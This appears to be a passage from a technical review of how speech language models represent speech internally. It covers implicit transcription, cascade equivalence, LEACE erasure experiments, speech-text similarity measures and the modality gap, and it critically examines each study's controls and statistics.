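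The most obvious explanation is that good training improves both implicit transcription and the model's answers. The models differ in size, starting point and training data, and the recipe that produces implicit transcription is also a better way to train a speech language model. Maimon and colleagues had shown this with models built from Qwen2.5-0.5B. On tests of meaning, interleaved training beat speech-only training after as few as 5,000 steps, or about 720 million tokens. Starting from a text model also helped, though its advantage in prediction loss shrank as training went on. A model that started from a text model and had interleaved training would probably answer questions about bananas and capital cities better, even if the words in its middle layers had no effect on its answers.

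Sternberg and colleagues describe the correlation only as an association and note that it leaves much of the variation between models unexplained. Some randomly initialised models have transcription scores above zero but still do poorly on the facts. The researchers also do not identify which attention heads or layers produce the text, or test whether the rest of the model uses it.

One such test would be to strengthen the internal text and retest the facts, which they leave to future work. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) instead erases text information from the hidden states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio while the models work on a task.

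## Whether the model relies on its internal transcript

Billa compared the answers of speech language models with those of cascades, then interfered with the hidden states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio to see what their answers depend on. Both are encoder-and-adapter models, so the results may not apply to the interleaved models in which Sternberg and colleagues found implicit transcription.

### When a transcript is enough

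The cascade equivalence hypothesis covers tasks in which only the words matter. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer. The condition is:

I(A; Y | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, A) ≈ 0

H(Y | T) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the transcript, and H(Y | T, A) is the uncertainty that remains after also hearing the recording. If the difference is close to zero, hearing the recording adds almost nothing. "What is the capital of France?" has the same answer in any tone of voice, but whether "great job" is sarcastic often depends on the tone, so a task about sarcasm doesn't meet the condition.

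When a transcript contains everything a task needs, the hypothesis predicts that a speech language model will give the same answers as a cascade with the same text model, including the same wrong ones. This is an empirical claim about current models, because a speech language model could still make mistakes of its own on such tasks.

The cascade has to use the same text model as the speech language model because text models differ a good deal. The Ultravox version in these tests contains Llama-3.1-8B. If the cascade used Qwen2-7B, the two systems would disagree wherever Llama and Qwen disagree about written text, and nobody could tell how much of the disagreement came from speech. A speech language model could also beat a cascade just because its text model is better.

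### Agreement and shared errors

Billa tested Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Google's Gemini against cascades that use Whisper as the recogniser. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that happen by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On AG News, a task of sorting news items into four topics, Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed with a kappa of 0.93. If the topics are equally common, chance agreement is 25%, so the two systems gave the same answer on about 95% of items. Their wrong answers matched 96% of the time, whereas two systems picking at random among the three wrong topics would match a third of the time.

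Agreement is easy to reach on AG News, though. A word like "football" or "stocks" usually reveals the topic, so most of the errors probably come from the text model, which both systems share. Across the tasks where a transcript is enough, Ultravox's kappa ranged from about 0.74 to 0.93 and Qwen2-Audio's from 0.54 to 0.85. On a two-way task with balanced answers, a kappa of 0.54 would mean agreement on only 77% of items. So Ultravox behaves much like a cascade on these tasks, while Qwen2-Audio only partly does.

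Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio both use an encoder from Whisper, which also produces the cascade's transcripts. If that encoder represents a word badly, a speech language model and its matched cascade may both get the word wrong, whether or not the speech language model forms anything like a transcript.

Speech recognisers sometimes write the word that the context suggests instead of the word that was spoken. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences in which an unlikely word sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then used activation patching, replacing the output of individual components with the same components' output for white noise, and checked whether the model now wrote the spoken word.

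Patching restored it in 136 of Whisper's 153 cases and 176 of Qwen2-Audio's 251. Encoder patches worked in 130 and 171 of these cases, respectively. The encoder and decoder counts overlap heavily, so a case seems to count if any one of many patches works, which is a generous criterion. Still, the encoder already seems to favour expected words, although people usually assume that it handles sound and the decoder handles context. A cascade and a speech language model could therefore share such errors through the encoder alone.

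The same encoder also represents some meaning. Linear probes on its last layer distinguished pairs of categories, such as countries and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6%. To see how the encoder builds up its output, Glazer and colleagues skipped its upper layers and passed the output of earlier layers to the decoder. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", Whisper's decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" from layer 26 of 32, which is fluent but mostly wrong. Many outputs from layers 27 to 30 turned into repetition loops, and correct transcripts appeared only in the last two layers.

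Qwen2-Audio failed differently. When given unfinished encoder states, it produced "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, regardless of the speaker's language. The sentence probably comes from a collection of acted emotional speech in the model's training data.

Standard interpretability tools worked well on these recognisers. The logit lens showed that both models assign little probability to the token they eventually output until about layer 20 of the decoder. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase hundreds of times, and the researchers traced most of this repetition to cross-attention, the part of the decoder that reads from the encoder. Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and intervening on a single attention head in layer 18 suppressed it by 78.1%. Interventions on self-attention and the feed-forward networks had no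 measurable effect.

### Noise

Billa's condition assumes a correct transcript. Real recognisers make mistakes, particularly in noise, and the audio may then contain useful information that the recogniser's transcript lacks. A speech language model should have its best chance of outperforming a cascade in these cases.

Billa found the reverse. At 0 dB, where speech and noise are equally strong, the cascades lost 0.5% to 4.2% of accuracy, while the speech language models lost 3.9% to 12.7%. Some speech language models that beat the cascades on clean recordings trailed them by up to 7.6% at 0 dB. Billa concludes that current speech language models are expensive cascades in most deployed uses, and that they perform worse than actual cascades in noise.

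Two later studies of Qwen2.5-Omni contradict the part about noise. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, gave the model a written passage and a question about it in synthesised Korean speech. They compared it with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which closely matches the text model inside Qwen2.5-Omni. On clean speech, Qwen2.5-Omni gave exactly the right answer 76.1% of the time and the cascade 72.3%. At −10 dB, where the noise is ten times as strong as the speech, the scores were 55.5% and 45.6%.

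In the second study, *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained both systems only on written commands, then tested them on spoken commands with a babble of other voices in the background. At 0 dB, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni got 65.8% of commands right on a public smart-home test, compared with 60.2% for the cascade. On the researchers' own test, the scores were 55.3% and 44.8%. The advantage was less consistent for exact details such as names and dates, and with the 3-billion-parameter models the cascade was sometimes slightly ahead.

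Individual errors suggest how the two systems differ. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", so the cascade looked for an object called "feet", while Qwen2.5-Omni turned the heat down. In another case, Whisper correctly transcribed a request for rap music, but Qwen2.5-Omni chose rock. A text model given the word "rap" is unlikely to make that mistake. Perhaps Qwen2.5-Omni keeps several candidate words open until it can use the context to choose between them, which would help with "heat" and hurt with "rap". Or its internal recogniser might be better than Whisper but still make occasional mistakes. These studies compared only outputs, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. They do show that Billa's result under noise depends on the particular models and test conditions.

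### What kind of text the layers hold

Billa used probes and the logit lens to look for text inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. One probe was used to recover the transcript's characters in order. In Qwen2-Audio, it recovered about half of them where the speech enters the text model and 29% at layer 31. In Ultravox, it recovered 3% at the start and 20% at layer 31. So much of the spelling is already readable when speech enters Qwen2-Audio's text model, while Ultravox's text model has to make it readable.

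Billa attributes this difference to a cross-attention design in Qwen2-Audio. That explanation is doubtful because descriptions of the model's adapter conflict. A second paper by Billa, *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026), describes it as linear, while a Stanford-led study describes it as a multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network.

That study, *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025), examined what kind of text the adapter's output resembles. For each vector from the adapter, the researchers found the nearest token in the text model's vocabulary, using cosine similarity after subtracting the average embedding. They then checked whether the tokens for each spoken word matched the word itself, its translation, a word with a related meaning, or the word's sound. They tested SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal on 1,000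 utterances in each of 12 languages.

In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which use Whisper encoders, the tokens often gave the meaning in English, even for languages that weren't in the combined model's training data. In one French example, "mort" (died) came out as "died" and "mardi" (Tuesday) as "Sunday". Phi-4-Multimodal's tokens more often spelled out the sound in English fragments. For example, the French word "mari" (husband) came out as "mixtures", "aris" and "ari". The researchers suspect that the encoders cause this difference, because Whisper also learned to translate speech into English, while Phi-4's encoder learned only to transcribe. But the three models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

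This method could classify at most about half of the words. The test for sound is also loose, because a word passes if just half of its speech sounds appear in the right order across all of its tokens, and a word in Qwen2-Audio can have nine tokens. The text model therefore often receives an English gloss or a rough sound spelling, but for many words this method can't identify what it receives.

Billa used the logit lens to decode the top token at each audio position, then counted how many of these tokens occur anywhere in the correct transcript. In Ultravox, the share rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 14.9% at layer 24 and 34.2% at layer 31. In Qwen2-Audio, it peaked at 22.6% at layer 28, and the decoded text included fragments in several languages. Even Ultravox's best output was closer to a paraphrase than a transcript. For a recording that mentions the House of Commons on April 27th 1992,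 it included "the House of Commons in July".

### Giving the decoded text to a second model

Billa then tested whether this rough text is enough to do the task by giving a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B the same instructions and the text that the logit lens decodes at layer 31 of Ultravox. If the copy answers as Ultravox does, the decoded text must contain enough information to produce those answers.

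| Task | Ultravox's agreement with the Whisper cascade (κ) | Ultravox's agreement with the copy (κ) | Accuracy of the copy | Accuracy of Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 0.933 | 0.943 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.737 | 0.141 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.800 | 0.253 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| MELD (emotion) | 0.556 | 0.154 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

On AG News, the copy agreed with Ultravox slightly more than the Whisper cascade did. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative sentences from film reviews, it did little better than chance. According to Billa, a few keywords are enough to identify the topic, but sentiment can depend on a "not" that the decoding loses.

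However, a word that first becomes readable at an audio position at layer 31 comes too late for the answer to make much use of it, if any. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and attention in each layer reads states from the layer below. The answer has to depend on earlier states, and at layer 20 only 7.6% of the decoded tokens were in the transcript. The AG News result therefore shows that the text decoded at layer 31 is sufficient for the task, but not that Ultravox uses it. Similarly, the failure on SST-2 doesn't show that Ultravox lacks a good transcript, since the earlier layers may hold the words in a form the lens can't read.

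### Erasing the text

The most direct test is to remove the text and see what breaks. Billa uses LEACE, a method for erasing whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a property. *LEACE* (2023) gives the formula for a hidden state x:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

It works in four steps:

1. Collect many hidden states together with labels for the property, and subtract the average state μ.
2. Multiply by W, which rescales and rotates the states so that they vary equally in every direction. This is called whitening.
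3. Apply P, which keeps only the part of each state that lies along directions correlated with the labels.
4. Undo the whitening with W⁺, and subtract the result from the original state.

For example, suppose each hidden state consists of two uncorrelated numbers, and the property is whether the current letter is "k". Half the letters are "k". The first number averages 4 for "k" and 2 for other letters, and the second averages 1 in both cases. LEACE then sets the first number to 3 everywhere and leaves the second alone, so (4.5, 7) becomes (3, 7).

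After the erasure, the average state is the same for every label. The paper proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if this condition holds. Among all linear edits that achieve it, with or without a constant shift, LEACE changes the states least in average squared distance. Information about the label that is encoded nonlinearly can survive the erasure.

Billa erased text information at nine layers at once. The largest set of text directions has 159 dimensions, out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and two smaller sets cover characters in order and character counts without order. For comparison, Billa also erased 159 random dimensions and two dimensions that predict loudness and pitch. Each table cell gives percent accuracy for Ultravox, then Qwen2-Audio.

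| Erased | Dimensions | AG News | SST-2 | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9 / 80.6 | 86.1 / 83.0 | 70.4 / 63.6 |
| Text, largest set | 159 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Characters in order | 49 | 9.0 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 |
| Character counts | 48 | 5.9 / 20.1 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 19.6 / 6.5 |
| Loudness and pitch | 2 | 70.0 / 75.1 | 70.4 / 79.1 | 50.8 / 57.1 |
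| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 51.0 |
| Guessing | | 25 | 50 | 20 |

Erasing the text representations destroyed performance, while erasing the same number of random dimensions mostly did not. Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary for these tasks.

### Why zero is too low

SST-2 has two possible answers, so a model that always answered "positive" would be right about half the time without using the recording. To score 0% while still choosing one of the two answers, a model would have to identify the right answer and give the other one every time. The models that scored 0% almost certainly stopped giving usable answers.

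The collapse probably occurs because the erasure continues while the model generates its answer, which is also text. If the model can't represent characters at the positions where it writes, it can't write "positive", however well it understood the speech. The collapse therefore combines damage to the model's understanding of speech with damage to its production of text, and the experiment can't separate the two.

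Results from text models suggest that the second effect can be large. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of the text model Pythia-6.9B. The average prediction error rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, compared with 2.66 for a baseline that uses only how common each token is. So erasing a few grammatical directions throughout a model can make its predictions worse than those of a baseline that ignores context.

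The smaller erasures also fit this reading. In Ultravox, erasing characters in order left SST-2 at 63.8% but cut AG News to 9.0%. AG News was the task that could be solved from a few badly decoded keywords, so it should have dropped least if the erasure mainly removed the words of the recording. Damage to the model's ability to write topic names would explain the pattern better, although nobody has tested this.

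The random control doesn't rule out such damage. It erases as many dimensions as the text erasure does, but a random direction seldom affects the output much. In Ultravox, erasing the two dimensions for loudness and pitch did more harm on all three tasks than erasing 159 random ones. Random erasure still lowered each model's score on CommonsenseQA by about 12 points.

A good erasure test needs a second control, which Billa doesn't report. It adds the erased information back and checks whether performance recovers, as Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) describe in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They used LEACE to erase grammatical categories from the text model BERT. For the finer of two sets of categories, this cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 71%, while random erasure left it at 94%. Supplying the correct categories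 again raised accuracy to about 97%, so the loss came mainly from the missing categories.

A simple control for speech would be to run the same erasure while the model answers written questions. If accuracy also falls to zero there, the erasure has broken the text model in general. Billa could also erase only at the audio positions and stop before the answer begins. If accuracy still fell to the level of guessing, that would be strong evidence that the models need the text at those positions. The current experiment shows only that the models can't work without directions that predict text, which is not very surprising because their output is text.

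### Interventions that leave the answer intact

Billa's second paper uses a gentler test that changes only the adapter's output. It identifies the directions along which that output varies most, then compares how much speech and ordinary text vary along each one. A direction counts as specific to speech if text varies less than half as much as speech along it, and as aligned with text otherwise.

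In Qwen2-Audio, five speech-specific directions account for 97.6% of the variance, yet removing them lowered the model's prediction loss by 0.1%. Removing five text-aligned directions, which account for only 1.8% of the variance, raised the loss by 1.0%. This supports the idea that the model depends mostly on the text-like part of its input. But a 1.0% rise is small, and text-aligned directions don't necessarily encode a transcript.

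Another option is to swap part of a hidden state between recordings. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) does this for emotion recognition.

Swapping the part that the output layer can detect changed the models' answers, but swapping the rest changed at most about 2% more of them than a control did.

A third approach blocks the flow of information between positions in the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, studied four newer models: Audio-Flamingo-Next, MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni. They set selected attention scores to minus infinity in five neighbouring layers at a time, so that one group of positions could no longer attend to another. They did this while the models transcribed audiobook recordings and while they answered multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other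 sounds.

Transcription generally worsened most when the output positions couldn't attend to the audio positions. Question answering depended more on an indirect route, in which information passes from the audio to the positions of the written prompt and from there to the answer. This suggests that a model uses different routes for the two tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether the information passed through the prompt positions consists of words or something else. The strength of the effects varied a lot between models. Blocking one route also shifts attention to the others, so a small effect doesn't prove that the blocked route carries no information.

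A behavioural result from the same study is hard to reconcile with a simple internal cascade. Zhang and colleagues joined two recordings end to end. The models still transcribed pairs of audiobook sentences well, with word error rates between 1.5% and 4.5%. The models were also given pairs of single-word commands and asked which words occurred and in what order. With one command at a time, all four models had scored at least 94%. With two, Qwen3-Omni scored 89%, but Step-Audio-R1 fell to 56%, Audio-Flamingo-Next to 44% and MiMo-Audio to 41%.

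A text model with both words written out should answer such questions easily. The audiobook sentences differ from the commands, so the models may have recognised the paired commands less well than the error rates suggest. Linear probes at the prompt positions still identified the commands with 78% to 87% accuracy, so in three of the four models much of the information was present but the answers didn't reflect it.

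## How close speech and text representations lie

Researchers use the logit lens and probes to look for particular words. They can also run the same sentence through a model twice, once spoken and once written, and measure how close the two sets of hidden states are. This gives one number per layer and needs no list of words, but it is harder to interpret than a decoded word.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

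*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a shared middle-layer space. The name comes from neuroscience, where some researchers think a central hub in the brain combines meanings from separate areas for sight, hearing and so on.

The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. Let h(a) be the hidden state for an input a, let b be an input in another format with the same meaning, and let u be an unrelated input in b's format. The first prediction is:

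sim(h(a), h(b)) > sim(h(a), h(u))

A recording's representation should lie closer to that of its own transcript than to that of a different recording's transcript. The prediction compares two similarities because a single raw score is hard to interpret in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The second prediction applies to models trained mostly on one kind of data, usually English text. If e(t) is the output layer's vector for token t, then:

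sim(h(a), e(next word in English)) > sim(h(a), e(next word in a's own format))

For example, after a Chinese phrase meaning "This paper is so hard to", the hidden state should be closer to the English word "write" than to its Chinese equivalent.

Wu and colleagues tested the second prediction on Chinese, arithmetic and computer code, which are all text. They did not test it on images or audio because many models that accept these have no image or audio tokens to compare with.

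Their audio experiments used SALMONN and did not test speech. In the first, they took 1,000 ten-second clips of everyday sounds with labels such as "duck quacking", and found that in the middle layers the clips were closer to their own labels than to others. In the second, the logit lens gave the words of the right label a higher probability than those of a random one. In the third, they played animal sounds, asked "Is this animal a mammal?" and, at layer 13, added the difference between the output-layer vectors for two animals. The answers shifted towards the animal whose vector they had added. So a direction defined by written words can change the model's answer about a sound, though this may not hold for spoken sentences.

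Interleaved models do have speech tokens in their vocabulary, so the second prediction can be tested on them. Sternberg and colleagues found that text tokens dominate in the middle layers, which roughly matches the prediction, although they added up all text tokens instead of comparing two possible next words.

### Thirty languages

In *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), Lee, Liu and colleagues ran spoken and written versions of the same sentences, in 30 languages, through SALMONN, the translation model Seamless, and SONAR, which turns each sentence into a single vector. Only SONAR's training explicitly brings speech and text representations together.

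Their measure, SVCCA, can compare vectors of different lengths, which is useful when speech and text go through separate encoders. It works as follows:

1. Average the hidden states over each sentence, which leaves one vector per sentence.
2. For speech and text separately, keep the directions that account for 90% of the variance.
3. Find pairs of directions, one from each side, along which the sentences' values correlate as strongly as possible.
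4. Average the correlations, which gives a score from 0 to 1.

A high SVCCA score doesn't mean that the vectors are close. If every speech vector were the matching text vector turned by 90 degrees, SVCCA would be 1 and cosine similarity would be 0.

In all three models, the similarity between speech and text dipped in the first layers and then rose with depth. In SALMONN it levelled off and fell slightly towards the end. The similarity was lower for languages with less training data. In Seamless and SALMONN, a written sentence was nearly always less similar to its own recording than to its closest written translation. In SONAR, the opposite was true for most languages, so explicit training can remove the difference.

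SALMONN accepts audio and text only together, so Lee and colleagues ran both as one sequence and separated the hidden states afterwards. If the text was a transcript of the recording, attention could have carried information from one to the other and raised the score.

### Shared neurons

Later work suggests that measures over whole vectors are a poor way to look for a hub. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how three models represent recordings and short descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry". The descriptions covered emotions, animal sounds, languages and the speaker's gender.

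For each task, they made a grid of cosine similarities between every audio label and every text label. Whether the labels matched accounted for at most 9.7% of the variation in a grid, and for less than 2% outside the animal sounds. Between 88% and 100% of the variation came from labels that were similar to everything. The first prediction can still hold, since it requires only that matching pairs score higher than others, but the margin may be tiny compared with differences unrelated to meaning.

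Lin and colleagues then looked at individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. They picked the 100 or 200 neurons most specific to a label in audio, did the same for text, and counted how many neurons were in both sets. With this measure, matching accounted for 9% to 92% of the variation, more than with cosine similarity in every case.

Shifting the shared neurons by amounts calculated only from text also changed the models' answers. For 42 of 72 combinations of model and label, this made the target answer significantly more likely than shifting random neurons did. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it could make the model report "happy" for every silent recording. The effect was much weaker in DeSTA2.5-Audio, where it was significant for only 7 of 24 labels. That model also receives a Whisper transcript of any speech, which gives it another source of information, at least about the language.

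This supports a limited kind of hub, in which the vectors share a few components but otherwise differ. SVCCA subtracts averages first, so it is less affected by labels that resemble everything. However, it can find a correspondence that no later layer uses.

### Direction and distance

The most detailed study of whole vectors is *Understanding the Modality Gap*, by Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They trained eight encoder-and-adapter models, which let them compare checkpoints and training methods. The models combine Whisper's encoder with one of four text models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama-3.1-8B. An adapter merges every five encoder vectors into one, so each second of speech takes up ten positions.

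Each text model was trained in two ways, once by updating all its weights and once by low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The LoRA versions have only 9 to 20 million trainable parameters in the text model. All eight versions were trained on 1,604 hours of synthetic English speech.

To compare a spoken question with its written form, the researchers averaged the hidden states at each layer into one vector for speech, s, and one for text, t. They then calculated the cosine similarity of s and t and the Euclidean distance between them:

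Euclidean distance = ‖s − t‖

Unlike cosine similarity, the distance also depends on the vectors' lengths. In all eight models, cosine similarity rose with depth, so the speech and text vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions. But the distance between them also rose, especially in the deeper layers.

These two trends are compatible, as an example with two dimensions shows:

| Layer | Speech vector | Text vector | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
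|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Late | (8, 6) | (6, 8) | 0.96 | 2.83 |

The late vectors point in nearly the same direction, but they are ten times as long, so even a small angle between them leaves their ends further apart.

Xiang and colleagues interpret the growing distance as a divergence in magnitude that probably reflects characteristics specific to speech or text. This doesn't follow, because the speech and text vectors in the example have equal lengths in both layers and the distance still doubles. In a real model, every layer adds to the residual stream, so hidden states tend to get longer with depth whatever the input. Dividing the distance by the average length of the two vectors would show whether it grows for any other reason.

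The trend in cosine similarity also depends on which tokens are measured. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) averaged representations over the model's written reasoning and answer instead of the question. In their version of Phi-4-Multimodal, the similarity between responses to spoken and written questions fell with layer depth.

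### What averaging does

Averaging over positions can raise cosine similarity because hidden states in a transformer usually share a common direction whatever the input. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) explains that one cause is a few dimensions with unusually large values, which can dominate the cosine.

Mitra and Kumar (2026) worked out the consequences in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. They model each hidden state as a common vector μ plus random noise:

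h_i = μ + σ ε_i

When we average n such states, μ stays the same and the noise shrinks by a factor of √n. Longer inputs therefore have averages closer to μ, and so closer to each other. For two unrelated inputs with m and n positions, the expected similarity is about:

cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

Here d is the number of dimensions, and ρ compares the size of the noise with the size of the common vector. Mitra and Kumar checked the formula on random vectors with ρ at about 41. At that value, two single vectors have an expected similarity of 0.02. For ten text tokens and an unrelated four-second recording, the expected similarity is 0.31 at ten speech positions a second. With the same text and recording, it rises to 0.37 at 25 positions a second.

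Real speech won't follow the formula exactly. Neighbouring positions in a recording resemble each other, so averaging them removes less noise than the formula assumes. Speech and text may also have different common directions, in which case the averages for long inputs mostly show the angle between typical speech and typical text, whichever sentences we choose. Mitra and Kumar tested code, written languages and images, but not speech. In four code models, differences in length alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in a published measure of similarity to Python.

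Length alone can't explain the trends in Xiang and colleagues' models, because a recording has the same number of positions at every layer and checkpoint. But the common direction could get stronger with depth or training, which would raise the similarity of all pairs. Xiang and colleagues compared only matching pairs. Comparing mismatched pairs as well, as Wu and colleagues did, would distinguish this effect from a real match in meaning.

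Researchers can also pair each speech position with a text token instead of averaging. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) does this with a different measure, CKA, and still finds speech and text aligned in a broad band of middle layers.

### The link with the modality gap

After training, the eight models scored on average 16.5 points lower on spoken questions than on the same questions in writing. Xiang and colleagues compared this modality gap with cosine similarity averaged over all layers. For the models with low-rank fine-tuning, higher similarity went with a smaller gap, and a linear fit explained 75% of the variation in the gap. With full fine-tuning, it explained 39%.

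Euclidean distance showed a weaker relation overall, but a clearer one within a model family. Under low-rank fine-tuning, R² was 0.88 for the Llama models and 0.64 for the Qwen models. Under full fine-tuning, it was 0.53 for Llama and 0.27 for Qwen.

The R² of 0.75 is calculated across checkpoints, many of which come from the same training run. The published results cover five checkpoints for each model. Similarity rose during training, and in all four low-rank models the gap shrank at every successive checkpoint. Anything else that changes steadily during training, including the number of steps completed, would also correlate with the gap. As with implicit transcription and factual accuracy, training could be improving both similarity and the gap without one causing the other.

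The gap is also a difference between two scores, so it can shrink because the model gets worse at text. This matters when comparing the training methods. These are averages over the four models at the last checkpoint:

| Training | Spoken questions | Written questions | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | 44.0 | 65.9 | 21.9 |
| Full | 44.1 | 55.2 | 11.0 |

Full fine-tuning halves the gap without improving the answers to spoken questions. A developer who used the gap to choose a training method would pick the one that damaged the text model more. The gap is more informative within the low-rank runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell by about 22 points between the first and last checkpoints, with 17 points coming from better answers to speech and 5 from worse answers to text.

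### Matching word by word

Xiang and colleagues also matched each text token to the speech position with the most similar hidden state, then checked whether these positions came in the same order as the text. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.85 with cosine similarity and 0.70 with Euclidean distance. The two measures gave the same match for 59% of tokens.

*Prompting Large Language Models with Speech Recognition Abilities* (2023) reported a similar pattern earlier, in speech recognisers built from LLaMA. That was expected, because those models had to repeat the words in order. The ordering is more interesting in Xiang and colleagues' models, which they trained to answer questions.

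They turned it into an Alignment Path Score, which takes each text token's highest similarity to any speech position and averages it over all tokens and layers:

APS = average over layers and text tokens j of max over speech positions i of sim(h_i, h_j)

Under low-rank fine-tuning, the score explained 81% of the variation in the gap, compared with 75% for the averaged vectors. That improvement is small given how few independent training runs there were, and there was no clear one with full fine-tuning. Taking the maximum also favours longer recordings, since they have more positions.

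Speech and text appear to match much less closely under a stricter measure. *ALAS*, by Mousavi, Wang and colleagues (2025), starts from the speech positions instead. For each position within a word, it measures how strongly the hidden state favours the right text token over the others in the sentence. A score of 1 means all tokens look equally likely, and lower is better. The best score for any layer across four models and three tasks was 0.90, and the scores on emotion recognition were between 0.99 and 1.10.

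The two results are compatible because Xiang and colleagues' method keeps only the speech position that best matches a word's text token, while ALAS averages over all of the word's positions. A word can have one position that matches well and several that don't. Similarly, Sternberg and colleagues found the spoken word in the logit lens at only one or two of its positions.

ALAS also provides little evidence that similarity predicts accuracy. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, better alignment tended to go with higher accuracy, but the correlation of −0.43 was not statistically significant. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both had an alignment score of 0.90, but Qwen2.5-Omni answered 76% correctly and Qwen2-Audio 54%.

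### Rotating and rescaling speech

To go beyond correlations, Xiang and colleagues changed the speech vectors and measured the effect on answers to spoken factual questions. One intervention rotated a speech vector to match the direction of its corresponding text vector. The other rescaled it to the text vector's length. They applied each intervention to either the three worst-matching positions or every matched position. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

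| Model | Written question | Spoken question | Rotate three | Rotate all | Rescale three | Rescale all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, low-rank | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 42.9 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 58.8 | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 |

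The paper highlights relative improvements of 7.52% for Llama and 4.19% for Qwen from rotating three positions in the low-rank models. The absolute gains are 3.4 and 1.6 percentage points. The scores are consistent with a test of 553 questions, in which case Llama would have answered 19 more questions correctly, Qwen 9 more, and Qwen2-Audio 5 more.

Rotation helped most in the fully fine-tuned Qwen model but harmed the fully fine-tuned Llama model. Rescaling mostly did harm. After rescaling, one model answered a question about the biggest wasp by describing the Great Barrier Reef.

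Where rotation helps, it may do so simply because the target direction comes from the correct written question, which gives the model information about the right words. When asked "What do they speak in Brittany?", one model mistook "Brittany" for "Britain" and answered that people there speak English. After the researchers rotated three vectors towards the written version, it talked about Breton. This is a bit like correcting a transcript, which should help whether or not similarity matters in general. It is harder to explain some other corrected answers this way, including the one about the wasp, because the model had apparently understood those questions. Rotating the vectors towards a different question of the same length would be a useful control.

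### Training for similarity

If similarity improves answers, rewarding a model for it during training should help. Wang and colleagues tested this using reinforcement learning on two models of about 7 billion parameters. They started with a reward for correct, properly formatted answers. They then added a reward for similar hidden states in responses to spoken and written questions, a reward for responses with similar meanings (as judged by a separate model), or both. The scores are accuracy on spoken questions as a percentage of the original text model's accuracy on written ones.

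| Reward | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Plus similar hidden states | 95.6% | 98.4% |
| Plus similar meaning | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Plus both | 100.3% | 98.9% |

Rewarding similar hidden states helped Phi-4-Multimodal but slightly hurt Qwen2.5-Omni, which had much less room for improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward forces an already well-trained model to imitate text too rigidly. In both models, rewarding the meaning of the response worked better than rewarding the similarity of hidden states.

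Another experiment makes it harder to attribute Phi-4-Multimodal's gain to more similar hidden states. When they trained the model to answer correctly, using only written questions, its score on spoken questions reached 96.9%, slightly higher than with the reward for similarity.

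## Why matching representations still give different answers

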